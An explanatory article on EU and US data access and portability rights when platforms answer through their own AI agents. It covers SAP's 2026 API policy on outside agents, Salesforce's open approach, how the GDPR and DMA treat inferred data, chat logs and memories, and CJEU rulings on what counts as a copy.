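# Data access and portability rights when platforms answer through their own AI agents

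## How platform AI agents come between people and their data

In the European Union, data access and portability rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15, the right of access, lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds on them and receive a copy. Article 20, the right to portability, lets them receive certain data in a reusable format or ask the organisation to send it to another service. When legislators wrote these articles, a company would typically answer a request with a file, a web page or a letter. Companies now also run AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that look things up and carry out tasks when a user asks in ordinary words. A *platform agent* is an AI agent run by the company that holds the data.

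Someone who asks a platform's AI agent about their data usually gets text that a model wrote about the records, and may not see the records themselves. How much this matters depends largely on what other ways they still have to access the data.

### Five routes to the same records

| Route | How it works | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Human-facing pages | The user signs in and reads settings, orders or messages on screen | Records in a layout that the platform chose |
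| Data export | The user asks for a copy and the platform produces a file or set of files; Google Takeout is a familiar example | Records in bulk, often after a wait |
| API (application programming interface) | A program sends requests in a documented form | Records in a fixed structure, field by field |
| Platform agent | The user puts a question to the platform's own AI agent | Usually a written answer, sometimes a file or a link |
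| Delegated agent | An AI agent that the user chose acts on the platform with the user's permission | Whatever that agent can collect through the other four routes |

Pages, exports and APIs can leave things out, because the platform's engineers decide what goes into them. But they tend to leave out the same things each time. The same request against the same records should give the same result, so a user can count the rows, compare two files and complain about a missing column. An AI agent's written answer may differ from one attempt to the next.

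A delegated agent has no dedicated access route, so it has to read the pages, open an export, call the API or talk to the platform agent. A platform can therefore block it while leaving these routes open to people and ordinary programs. An *agent-only interface* is an arrangement in which some data or functions can be reached only through the platform agent.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user of a large shopping service types "show me everything you hold about me" into its agent. The service holds 40,000 records about this user (this and all later record counts are invented). Designs differ, but an agent that answers from stored records goes through roughly the same stages. The design makes the losses described at each stage possible, but only a test can show whether they occur with a particular platform's agent.

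The agent first needs permission to read the data. SAP, the German maker of business software, uses a strict version of this check. Its *Joule Agents Compliance Brief* (SAP, 2026) explains that an agent acting for a user holds a subset of that user's permissions, and that the system logs both the actions it allows and those it blocks. The permission rule stops an agent from reading a colleague's salary on someone's behalf, but it also limits what the agent can answer. If the shopper's account cannot open the advertising database, neither can the agent, and 4,000 records of inferred data (what the platform has concluded about the shopper's interests) are excluded before any search begins. The shopper may well have a right to see them, because the right of access does not depend on how the platform designed its account permissions. Anyone allowed to read a log of blocked actions would be able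 to see that these records were left out.

The agent then retrieves records from the 36,000 that remain. It can send a structured query, such as a request for all orders under one customer number, which returns every match if the agent picks the right tables and requests every page of results. It can also run a similarity search, in which software turns the question and each record into lists of numbers, then returns the records whose numbers are closest to the question's, up to a fixed limit. Similarity search works well for "when did I buy the blue kettle?" but badly for "everything", because no record resembles "everything" much more than another does, and the limit cuts the list regardless. SAP warns in its guidance on outside agents that an agent working on raw business APIs, without added information about what the data mean, is poor at finding the right items. Suppose the search returns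 9,000 records.

The model may not be able to take in all 9,000 records. Its input has a maximum length, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words), and long inputs cost money well before they reach it. In an article that SAP sponsored in VentureBeat, SAP executive Anirban Majumdar described a query for one employee's manager and peers that used 565,000 tokens (about $1.70) with a standard connection and 80,000 (about $0.24) with one that supplied business context. The figures are SAP's own illustration and favour its design, but 565,000 tokens is still the length of several novels, for a question about a handful of colleagues. Developers respond by ranking, trimming and summarising what the model receives. Dhawal Joshi, who is responsible for SAP's API platform, argued for trimming in a webinar covered in *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026) by ASUG, a user group for SAP customers. He said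 that a leaner tool serves the agent better because a verbose reply can swell the model's input and make invented answers more likely. A leaner tool may also pass on fewer fields, and the user cannot tell which ones were left out. Of the 9,000 records in our example, 1,800 reach the model.

The model also receives the operator's instructions, which the platform places ahead of the user's question and the user does not normally see. The platform may use them to have the model keep answers short, send legal requests to a help page, or avoid discussing how the service ranks its customers. An instruction to be brief is enough to make the model answer a request for all of a user's data with a summary, even if no one meant to conceal anything.

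When the model then writes its answer, it can merge two similar purchases, round a date, turn "probably interested in baby products" into "interested in family topics", or state something that no record contains. The same request may produce a different answer the next time. When Techzine (2026), a European technology publication, pressed SAP on this unpredictability, its chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, replied that clear, rule-based processes should use standard automation through public APIs instead of an agent. A request for all of one's records looks very much like such a process, because the right output depends on what the database contains and requires little judgment. An agent might instead report 90 records individually and cover the rest with phrases like "various orders since 2019".

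Last, an output filter checks the text before the user sees it. The filter, which may be a set of rules or a second model, looks for other people's personal details, security information or content the platform does not allow. Removing third parties' details can also delete a whole message thread. Here the filter removes nine records, which leaves 81.

Completeness is the share of the records due to the user that the user actually gets. In this chain it is the product of the shares that survive each stage:

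0.90 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.002

That is 81 of 40,000 records, or 0.2%. Perfecting both the permission check and the filter would raise the result only to 100 records, or 0.25%, because nearly all the loss happens in retrieval, selection and writing. Better models with longer inputs would reduce some of that loss. A simpler fix is to let the agent start the platform's ordinary export and hand over the file. The records would then never pass through the model, and the answer would be as complete as the export.

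### SAP's restriction on outside agents

The clearest documented case of a company steering AI traffic towards its own agent comes from SAP, whose software large firms use to run their accounts, purchasing, stock and personnel records. SAP's platform agent is Joule, a family of assistants and specialised agents. The dispute is about section 2.2.2 of the API policy SAP published on 27 April 2026.

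SAP (2026) prohibits the use of its APIs to work with generative AI, or with fully or partly autonomous AI, when these systems "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls". The same section bars "scraping, harvesting, or systematic and/or large-scale data extraction or replication". Both bans exempt "SAP-endorsed architectures, data services, or service-specific pathways". Under the first ban, a conventional program may still call a published API in an order its programmer fixed, for a purpose SAP has documented, but an agent that chooses its next call as it runs must use an endorsed route. Section 3 forbids workarounds through proxies or custom code and allows SAP to throttle, suspend or end access. Section 4 preserves any legal duty SAP has to provide exports or portability.

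Customers' options then depend on what SAP endorses. At Sapphire, the company's conference in May, Saueressig said that the only way for agentic use is A2A via Joule, in Techzine's paraphrase. A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open protocol through which agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. A customer's own agent sends its request to Joule, which interprets it, fetches the data and replies. The firm therefore reaches its own data through two language models, and pays for both. In slides on the policy, SAP has responded to the charge by saying that customers may use any AI platform they like, provided that it connects through an endorsed architecture built on A2A or on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which an agent calls tools and data sources.

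SAP gives system load and security as its reasons. Christof Momm, a lead software architect at the company, said in a webinar covered by ASUG that agents with little context work by trial and error and so make many more calls. In some products, traffic grew so sharply that SAP throttled certain customers to protect others on the same system. Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, made the same point about "millions of calls" in remarks quoted in ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. SAP's security concern is that the software linking agents to business systems is new and often badly secured. Majumdar noted that in the week SAP published the policy, a self-spreading attack compromised hundreds of software packages, including some from the SAP ecosystem.

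In the article for SAP, Majumdar also argues that an agent that follows a sales order through delivery, billing and accounting learns how SAP has modelled a business. SAP regards that model as something it built over five decades and need not let others extract. This argument has little to do with overloaded servers, and it makes the policy look at least partly like protection of a commercial asset, although Majumdar denies that the policy is primarily a commercial move.

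DSAG, the user group for SAP customers in German-speaking countries, responded within two days. Its *New SAP API Policy* (2026) accepted that the security concerns were legitimate but objected that the restrictions appeared to go further than technically necessary. It also said that it was unclear whether the documents listing the permitted APIs were part of the contract, that the affected interfaces were not clearly identified, and that customers needed more time for the transition. Firms already running AI pilots did not know whether they could lawfully put them into production. These objections concern planning and contracts, and they come from customers who mostly want to stay with SAP.

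CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, went further. CISPE's *ECCO should scrutinise SAP* (2026) raised concerns about customer lock-in, restricted portability and a possible breach of competition law and of the Data Act, the EU law on access to data and on switching between cloud services. CISPE said it would ask the European Cloud Competition Observatory, which it set up itself, to examine the policy. Some CISPE members sell services that compete with SAP's, and a request for scrutiny does not establish a breach. The competition concern still has some substance, because the rule affects tools that many customers already have. In a DSAG survey cited by Techzine, 3% of SAP customers had Joule in production, while 77% of those active in AI used Microsoft Copilot. Saueressig called the survey unrepresentative, with fewer than 100 organisations taking part. In October, according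 to Inside IT's *DSAG fordert Roadmaps statt KI-Visionen* (2026), DSAG's chairman was still saying that most member companies relied on AI from other suppliers.

SAP has softened its position since May, mostly through guidance. By early July, ASUG reported, SAP had begun rolling out an MCP Gateway, a paid component that turns existing APIs into tools for outside agents. SAP had also agreed that customers could run MCP servers from other suppliers at their own risk. That concession weakens the security case for a general ban because it implies that customers can manage the danger under certain conditions. But the conditions are circular. SAP's guidance requires full compliance with the API policy, and specifically with the "General API Controls", which include section 2.2.2. That section requires SAP's endorsement, so customers have to treat the guidance itself as the endorsement. SAP also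 doesn't endorse every MCP tool it documents. In the guide to one of its MCP adapters, it warns that the adapter is not an endorsed route for giving agents access to SAP's application APIs, and refers readers to the architectures that are.

The Agent Gateway, SAP's preferred entrance for A2A traffic, was not yet available in July. On 27 October, in a press release for its TechEd conference, SAP (2026) announced that third-party agents could call Joule Agents through a governed gateway. MacDonald (2026), in *SAP TechEd in 2026*, described every SAP agent as reachable in this way, and Tredger (2026), in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, quoted chief technology officer Philipp Herzig as speaking of "full interoperability". The gateway lets outside agents communicate with Joule Agents, but a Joule Agent still reads the data. It is also unclear what using the gateway will cost. In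 May, the analyst firm Forrester noted in *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) that use was free until the end of 2026 and that SAP had published no prices for 2027. Forrester also found no figure in the policy for what counts as "large-scale" extraction.

SAP has so far applied a technical block to only one interface, ODP-RFC, an internal channel that customers used to copy data in bulk to other systems. SAP released a patch blocking that use on 9 June, and customers can suspend the patch until 31 December 2026. They can still use ODP over OData, a documented alternative.

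### Salesforce's opposite choice

Salesforce, which sells customer relations software, took the opposite approach the same month. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says APIs are the new UI*, Headless 360 opens the whole Salesforce platform, including the workplace chat service Slack and Salesforce's own agent product, Agentforce, to outside agents through APIs, MCP and a command line. Techzine counted more than 60 new MCP tools. An outside agent can start a workflow, create a record or run a report, and Salesforce carries out a predefined action without needing a second model to interpret the request. ServiceNow, another large supplier of business software, announced similar access for outside agents in May.

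Open access still comes with rules and fees. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* describes SAP as regulating how an agent enters and Salesforce as mostly regulating the result, through usage policies and per-conversation pricing for Agentforce. The Salesforce model is clearly better for checking completeness, because a customer who suspects that a platform agent has left something out can send another agent, or a plain script, to fetch the same records and compare. Salesforce's approach also suggests that a supplier comparable in size to SAP can accept agent traffic if it is limited and metered, although SAP would reply that its systems carry more sensitive transactions.

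Neither case settles anything about consumers. SAP's customers are firms, whereas the GDPR gives rights to living individuals. An employee whose file is stored in an SAP personnel system would normally send an access request to the employer, which decides why and how to use the data and must find a way to extract it. The dispute over section 2.2.2 concerns contracts, competition and the Data Act.

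### Adding an agent, favouring it, removing the rest

A platform that *adds* an agent gives users a convenience and leaves every older route to data and functions working as before. A platform that *favours* its agent keeps the other routes but makes them worse by comparison, for example by moving the export link three menus down, tightening API limits, or releasing new features in the agent first. A platform that *removes* the alternatives leaves the agent as the only way to reach some data or functions. The legal questions become more serious at each stage, and complainants often describe favouring as removal.

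SAP mostly belongs in the middle. People can still use its screens, ordinary programs can still call its published APIs, and SAP promises in its compliance brief that any task can always be done without AI. Access for outside agents is restricted, but since the summer they have had more than one way in. SAP comes closest to removal with its Knowledge Graph, a map of how a firm's orders, suppliers, accounts and staff relate to each other. According to Techzine, outside agents in May could reach the graph only through Joule, and the MCP Gateway supplied the data without the graph. At least in May, the graph's interface could fairly be called "agent-only".

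The SAP dispute concerns business software, so it does not show whether large consumer platforms such as social networks, shops and search companies have closed their exports in favour of an agent for any kind of data. That has to be checked separately for each platform and each category of data. Search history, for example, might appear on a page, in the export, or in an API that the user can authorise. If it appears in any of these, the agent is either an additional route to the data or the one the platform favours. If it appears in none of them but the agent can still recite it, the agent is an agent-only interface.

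Such an interface can also arise when the platform has not removed any existing access. An agent that remembers past conversations or builds a profile of the user's habits creates new records. If the platform's engineers never add those records to the export, they are available only through the agent from the start. Because no access was withdrawn, the user gets no withdrawal notice about them.

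## Working out which law covers the data

The GDPR applies to a record whether or not the platform has included it in an export, so a user can claim data in a platform agent's memory from the day the platform stores it. Other laws may also cover the same record, and they differ in who can claim data, what data they cover and how fast the holder must respond.

### Four questions, in order

Which law applies depends first on who is asking. A private person has GDPR rights against organisations of any size, and additional rights against a *gatekeeper*, a company that the European Commission has designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) because it controls an important platform service. A trader who sells through a marketplace or runs a shop page is a "business user" under the DMA and can claim data about that activity. A firm that buys cloud software has no right of access under the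 GDPR, so it relies on its contract and on the Data Act. The same person can be in two of these positions at once, such as a baker with a personal account and a page for the bakery.

The next step is to identify the kind of data. *Provided data* are what the user enters, such as posts or a date of birth. *Observed data* are what the platform records of the user's behaviour, such as clicks, locations and viewing times. *Inferred data* are what the platform concludes from both, such as an estimated income. Data that don't relate to an identifiable person, such as a shop's monthly sales total, fall outside the GDPR, but the DMA and the Data Act can still cover them.

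The next step is to identify the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, because GDPR duties fall on it. The controller is often not the company that built the agent. A shop whose support agent runs on another company's model is normally the controller for its customers' records. If the model's developer keeps the conversations to train its own systems, it becomes a controller for that use, and a customer can send a request to both companies.

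The last step is to check whether the holder is a gatekeeper for the service in question. The Commission designates companies for particular services, so a company can have DMA duties for one product but not another. Alphabet is a gatekeeper for Google Search but not for Gmail. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) explains that Gmail was not designated because email runs on open standards and Gmail is not an important gateway between businesses and users.

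These rights add up, and a person can cite several of them in one letter.

| Right | Claimant | Data covered | Who must comply | Deadline | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 (access) | Any individual | All personal data about that individual, including inferred data | Every controller | One month, extendable by two | National data protection authorities; courts |
| GDPR Article 20 (portability) | Any individual | Provided and observed data that the controller processes by automated means under consent or a contract | Every controller | One month, extendable by two | National data protection authorities; courts |
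| DMA Article 6(9) | End users and third parties they authorise | Data the user provided or generated by using the designated service, personal or not; inferred data disputed | Gatekeepers | Continuous, real-time access | European Commission; national courts |
| DMA Article 6(10) | Business users and third parties they authorise | Data that the business and its customers provide or generate on the designated service or on supporting services; customers' personal data only with their consent | Gatekeepers | Continuous, real-time access | European Commission; national courts |
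| Data Act, Articles 4 and 5 (connected products) | The person or firm that owns, rents or leases the product | Data from using the product and its related services, but not inferred data | The data holder, usually the manufacturer; most small firms are exempt | Without undue delay, and in real time where relevant and feasible | National authorities |
| Data Act, Articles 23 to 31 (cloud switching) | Customers of cloud services | The customer's input and output data, minus the provider's trade secrets | Cloud providers, including sellers of online software | Up to two months' notice, then normally 30 days | National authorities |
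| California Consumer Privacy Act | California residents | Personal information, including inferences that build a profile | For-profit businesses above set thresholds of revenue or data volume | 45 days, extendable by 45 | California Privacy Protection Agency; Attorney General |
| Utah Digital Choice Act | Utah users of social media | Personal data, including posts and social connections, but not the company's own inferences | Social media companies | Continuous sharing once the user consents | Utah Division of Consumer Protection |

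The Data Act has applied since September 2025. Its rules on connected products, such as cars, thermostats and smart speakers, cover a virtual assistant only so far as it interacts with one of those products. The owner of a smart speaker can claim the data created by telling its assistant to dim the lights, but not the data created by asking it for a soup recipe. The Act's rules on cloud switching matter more to firms like SAP's customers. They help customers leave or move work to another provider, and they prohibit switching charges from 12 January 2027. They do much less for a customer that wants to stay and have its own agent query the data every day.

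In the United States, these rights come mostly from state law. California's law expressly covers inferences, and the state's Attorney General said in a 2022 opinion that a business must disclose even those it generated internally, though it need not reveal trade secrets such as the algorithm behind them. The duty to supply a portable copy is narrower because it covers only information the business obtained from the consumer. Utah passed the Digital Choice Act in 2025, with a start date of 1 July 2026. The act is closer to the DMA than to the GDPR because it requires companies to maintain an interface through which other services can receive a user's data, but it applies only to social media.

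### Why access reaches inferences and portability does not

Article 15 of the GDPR covers all "personal data" about the person asking, which the regulation defines as any information relating to an identifiable individual. It doesn't matter who produced the information. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his script, and the EU Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments on it were the trainee's personal data. A platform's note that a user is "price-sensitive" is much the same, because it is also an assessment of one person by another party.

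A label that a platform attaches to a user and then acts on is more like an exam mark than like the legal analysis in *YS*, a case the platform could cite in objection. In that 2014 case, the same court held that the analysis in an immigration file, which was an official's reasoning about how the law applied, was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in the file were.

Article 20 covers only data that the person "has provided" to the controller. *What if you move on from your AI companion?*, an article on portability and AI agents, explains that EU data protection authorities interpret "provided" broadly to include observed data, such as search histories and raw smart meter readings. They exclude the profiles and categories that a company derives from such data. The right also does not apply when the company processes the data on a legal basis other than consent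 or contract, such as a legal obligation.

The two rights differ because they serve different purposes. People use access to check what an organisation has recorded or inferred about them and whether it is true, and a guess about someone's health or debts needs checking more than their date of birth does. Portability lets people take their own contribution to a competitor without also handing over the analysis that the first company added. But losing that analysis may keep users from leaving, because a new assistant that receives five years of raw messages still has to work out everything the old one had learned.

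It is less clear whether Article 6(9) of the DMA fills this gap. The article covers data that the user provided or that the user's activity generated, and it does not require the processing to be based on consent or a contract. *What if you move on from your AI companion?* reads it as including inferred data, because nothing in the provision excludes such data. A gatekeeper would answer that its own analysis generated the inference and the user's activity only supplied the data it analysed. The European Commission's examples of portable data are posts, likes, purchases and searches, all of which are provided by the user or observed. These examples do not settle the matter, but a user who wants to see inferences should cite Article 15 rather than rely on the DMA.

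### Chat logs, memories and profiles

The questions a user asks a platform's agent are provided data, so the GDPR rights of access and portability both cover them. The right of access should also cover the agent's replies, at least where they concern the user or are stored in a history tied to the user's account. It is less certain that the right to portability covers the replies, because the model wrote them. A reply that repeats the user's flight times restates provided data, while one that estimates the user's chances of getting a mortgage is an inference. If a platform exported only provided data, the user would receive all of their questions but only some of the replies. Article 20 sets a minimum, so the platform can release the whole conversation as long as it respects the rights of anyone else who appears in it.

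*Memories* are short notes that an agent saves for use in later conversations. "Is vegetarian" is provided data if the user said so, even though the model generated the wording. The same note is inferred data if the model deduced it from a year of recipe searches. The two notes may look identical in the database, so a platform can separate them for an Article 20 request only if it recorded where each came from. The lack of such a record is a weak reason for withholding all of them.

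A *user profile*, meaning a running summary of someone's tastes, habits and likely needs, is mostly inferred. The user can see it under Article 15 but generally can't demand it in portable form under Article 20. The GDPR still covers a profile stored as a list of numbers instead of sentences if the platform uses it to treat that user differently. Whether a list of numbers would count as a sufficient copy is a separate question.

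Unlike older databases, an agent that uses a language model can estimate a user's income from their purchase history on the spot, without having stored an estimate before. If the user sends an access request the day before, there is no estimate to disclose. Article 15 covers the purchases, but it gives no right to a list of every conclusion a model could draw from them. Once the estimate appears in a saved conversation or a memory, it becomes a record like any other.

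### Ten records on one social platform

Suppose a social network based in the EU, which the Commission has designated as a gatekeeper service, has added a platform agent. Its legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR are its contract with users for the feed and the agent, consent for advertising, and "legitimate interests" for security. One user also runs a bakery, set up as a company, which has its own page on the network.

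| Record | Origin | GDPR Article 15 | GDPR Article 20 | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A photo the user posted | Provided | Yes | Yes | Yes, 6(9) |
| 2. A log of videos watched, with viewing times | Observed | Yes | Yes | Yes, 6(9) |
| 3. A private message from a friend | Provided by the friend | Yes, subject to the friend's rights | Probably, subject to the friend's rights | Probably, 6(9) |
| 4. The advertising label "expecting a baby" | Inferred | Yes | No | Disputed |
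| 5. A security log of sign-ins and devices | Observed | Yes | No | Probably, 6(9) |
| 6. A question the user typed to the agent | Provided | Yes | Yes | Depends on the agent's status |
| 7. The agent's reply | Written by the model | Yes, where it relates to the user | Disputed | Depends on the agent's status |
| 8. The memory "is vegetarian", from the user's own words | Provided | Yes | Probably | Depends on the agent's status |
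| 9. The memory "worries about money", from the tone of several chats | Inferred | Yes | No | Disputed, and depends on the agent's status |
| 10. Weekly visitor totals for the bakery's page | Observed, aggregated | No | No | Yes, 6(10) |

Article 15 covers nine of the ten records, with some qualifications, and is the only right that clearly applies to the advertising label and the worry about money. The security log is observed data, like the viewing log, but Article 20 does not cover it because the network relies on neither consent nor contract to process it. The DMA does not require either legal basis. The bakery's totals identify nobody, so the GDPR does not apply, and the bakery must claim them as a business user.

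The same user in California could ask for the label and both memories under the state's privacy law, but the network might withhold the security log, since the statute excludes data generated for security from the "specific pieces" of information that a business must hand over. Utah's law clearly covers the photo but excludes the label. The EU's Data Act would cover none of the ten items, unless the user had talked to the agent through something like the company's smart glasses.

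### How the DMA treats AI agents

Whether the DMA covers records 6 to 9 depends on how the law classifies the agent. The DMA applies to ten categories of "core platform service", including social networks, search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. It defines a virtual assistant as software that handles demands, tasks or questions in almost any form and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. An agent that books restaurant tables and orders taxis easily meets this definition, but one that only answers questions like "what did I buy in May?" from the platform's own records arguably does not, because it gives no access to other services.

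A company has no duties for a service in a listed category until the European Commission designates that service. According to the Commission, a company must normally notify it of a service if two conditions hold. The group must have had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or have a market value of at least €75 billion. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of those three years. An assistant launched eighteen months ago therefore can't meet the test, however many people use it. The Commission can still designate a service that misses these thresholds, after a market investigation into whether it is an important gateway.

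The DMA can also cover an agent that has no designation of its own if it is part of a service the European Commission has already designated. According to the 2026 review Q&A on the Commission's *DMA Review* page, the DMA already covers AI that is an integral part of a designated service. For example, the Commission holds Alphabet responsible for making AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's results, comply with the DMA, and is monitoring them as part of Google Search.

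There is no general test for whether an AI component is an integral part of an existing service or a distinct service. The DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, which European regulators adopted in December 2025, acknowledged that it could be either and called for clarification of how far the DMA covers AI services. Meta offered Facebook and Messenger together for years, but the Commission designated them as separate services because one is a social network and the other a messaging service. By that logic, a general-purpose agent with its own tab and app looks like a separate service, while a button that summarises the comments under a post looks like part of the social network.

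For the user of the invented network, this classification determines whether Article 6(9) covers the chat log now or only after a further designation. Business users are better placed than individuals because Article 6(10), unlike Article 6(9), also covers services that a gatekeeper provides together with a core platform service or in support of it. A shop could use that wording to claim data about how customers reached it through the agent, even if the agent counts as a separate product.

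### What the 2026 review decided

The DMA requires the Commission to review it every three years. The first review, the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), appeared on 28 April 2026, after a separate consultation on AI. It concluded that the DMA was fit for purpose and needed no amendment, so it added no category for generative AI. The Commission named AI and cloud computing as priorities and promised to assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants. It also kept the option of updating the obligations later through the DMA's own procedures.

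At that point the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers for 23 services, none of them a virtual assistant, and no company had notified an assistant as meeting the numerical thresholds. On 8 December 2026 the Commission added the first two cloud services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which will have to meet the portability duties within six months (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). It still has not designated any assistant.

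Reports that the EU has "designated ChatGPT" refer to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and risks to society. The Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot as a very large online search engine under that law on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. None of these duties entitles users to their own chat history, which they still have to request under the GDPR. The designation could matter indirectly, because search engines are also a category under the DMA. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched" if OpenAI meets the thresholds.

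### Is existing law broad enough?

Many respondents to the Commission's AI consultation thought that the DMA could deal with most of the problems if the Commission enforced it strictly. There are good reasons to agree. The definition of a virtual assistant is wide enough to cover most agents that act on a user's behalf, the Commission already applies the rules on designated services to AI features inside them, and the cloud decisions show that it will designate services that miss the thresholds. Gatekeepers and their allies also opposed new rules, but on the grounds that competition in AI is strong and that regulating such young services would be premature.

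A large group of respondents wanted the law changed. Some asked for a category covering AI models and chatbots. The European Commission records that some also wanted data-sharing duties to extend to chatbot histories, which suggests they doubted that the current text covers them. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the Commission to designate dominant assistants immediately and to investigate whether foundation models, the general models that assistants run on, need their own category. Its complaint that the review committed the Commission to nothing concrete on AI is fair when applied to assistants, but a little harsh on AI as a whole, since two proceedings about Google's duties to rival AI services were already under way.

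*Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) argues against the whole approach because current rights leave data in company silos and give people only limited control. It proposes that individuals gather their data in a secure space of their own, where AI applications could use them. If that worked, it would matter much less whether an agent is legally a separate service, since the user would already have the records. But the data must first leave the platform, and for that the user needs the same rights that the paper criticizes as too weak.

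Existing law looks broad enough to let users find out what a platform holds about them. Article 15 covers nearly everything an agent stores about a person, regardless of who wrote it or how large the company is. There is a much stronger case that the law has a gap when a user wants to move to a rival. Article 20 leaves out the inferences, and the DMA may not cover an agent that is separate from a designated service. It does not cover a smaller platform's agent at all.

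Designation could close part of that gap, though slowly. The Commission opened its cloud investigations on 18 November 2025, and the duties will bind Amazon and Microsoft from June 2027, almost nineteen months later. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, has promised more investigations into AI and cloud services (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*). If one of those investigations concerned an assistant and moved at the same pace, the assistant's users would have to rely on the GDPR until mid-2028.

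## Judging whether an agent's answer meets the right of access

Whether a reply from a platform's agent satisfies the GDPR's right of access depends on Article 15, which sets out what people are entitled to receive, and Article 12, which sets out how and when they must receive it. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted both in a series of judgments since 2023. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains how it reads them in *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (EDPB, 2023). The guidelines don't bind the courts, but regulators tend to follow them when they handle complaints. They were written with letters, helplines and download buttons in mind, so applying them to AI agents takes some interpretation.

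### When a chat message counts as a request

Someone who types "show me everything you hold about me" to a platform agent has probably made a valid access request. According to the EDPB, people need not mention the GDPR, fill in a form or give a reason. A request is generally valid if it arrives through any contact channel the controller provides, even if the controller prefers another.

The exception is a channel clearly not meant for such requests. The EDPB's example is a fitness club customer who writes to the cleaners' email address, found on a notice in the changing room. A shopping agent that answers questions about the user's account is more like a personal account manager at a bank than like the cleaners. The bank should make reasonable efforts to redirect a request sent to that manager to the right department.

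The one-month deadline runs from the day the request reaches an official channel, whether or not anyone at the company notices. A platform whose agent treats a request as an ordinary question could miss the deadline without knowing it. Sending the same request to the platform's privacy contact as well is safer, because the platform may dispute that the chat message counted as a request.

### What the answer must contain

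| Requirement | GDPR article | What the platform must do | How an agent's answer can fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 15(1) and (2) | Confirm whether it processes the person's data, give access to them, and state the purposes, recipients, storage periods, sources and the person's rights | It describes the data but not who received them |
| Completeness | 15(3) | Supply a copy of all the personal data | It gives totals, examples or categories |
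| Form | 12(1) and 15(3) | Answer an electronic request in a commonly used electronic form | The user cannot download the answer |
| Intelligibility | 12(1) | Use a concise, clear and accessible form | It repeats internal codes without a key |
| Deadline | 12(3) | Reply without undue delay and within one month, or within three if the request is complex and the platform gives its reasons in the first month | It promises a file that never arrives |
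| Cost | 12(5) and 15(3) | Provide the first copy free | Only paying subscribers get the full answer |
| Rights of others | 15(4) | Protect other people's rights and release the rest | It drops a whole conversation because a friend's name appears in it |

A platform can't avoid these duties by pointing to the work involved. The EDPB says the right of access has no general exception for disproportionate effort, and a large workload does not by itself make a request "complex". A company that often needs a two-month extension probably needs better procedures.

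The rights of others are the most flexible ground for leaving something out. They include the platform's own trade secrets, but not its general commercial interest in withholding data. The platform must show that disclosure would cause harm in the particular case, then try to avoid that harm, usually by blacking out names or passages. It may decide whose right prevails only if that fails. In one of the EDPB's examples, a platform has restricted a gamer's account for cheating. The platform must disclose the logs that led to the restriction, including the dates and the cheating software it detected, but not how its detection system works.

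### What the court means by a copy

The leading case on completeness is C-487/21, *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (CJEU, 2023). In December 2018 a man asked CRIF, a company that sells credit assessments, for his data and for copies of the emails and database extracts that contained them. CRIF sent him a summary list of the data. The Austrian data protection authority found nothing wrong with this, so he went to court. The CJEU held that a copy must be a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all the personal data that the company processes, so a general description or a list of categories is not enough. Personal data include inferences, such as an estimate of someone's ability to pay.

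Under the judgment, a company has to supply extracts, whole documents or parts of a database only where the person needs them to exercise their GDPR rights. The court said that context is especially important for data generated from other data, and for empty fields that reveal something by being empty. Platforms hold plenty of both. A risk score of 71, for instance, means little without the entries behind it. A list can count as a copy if it contains all the person's data, and the court left it to the Austrian judges to decide whether CRIF's list was good enough.

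A second case, C-307/22, *FT v DW* (CJEU, 2023), concerned a patient who suspected his dentist of errors and asked for his records. German law let the dentist charge for them. The court held that the first copy must be free and that the patient did not have to give a reason, even though he wanted evidence for a claim against her. He could also have full copies of the documents in his file if he needed them to check that the data were accurate and complete.

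The CJEU added that if a dentist or doctor only summarised such records, relevant data might be left out or misstated, and the patient would find it harder to check them. The danger is, if anything, greater with a platform agent, because its model may have received only a fraction of the records, whereas a dentist can read the whole file before summarising it. This weakens the objection a shop could raise that the court's reasoning covers only medical records, which the GDPR singles out, and not browsing logs.

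Platforms may also cite the older *YS* judgment, in which the court accepted a "full summary" of someone's data. The court decided that case under the GDPR's predecessor, which did not mention a copy. The EDPB takes "full summary" to mean a compilation that includes all the data without the original documents, so it sees no conflict with the right to a copy. An insurer, for example, may gather years of emails with a customer into one file instead of forwarding each message. By the same logic, an agent may sort records into a table or explain the codes, as long as it doesn't omit or change any data.

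### Explaining an automated decision

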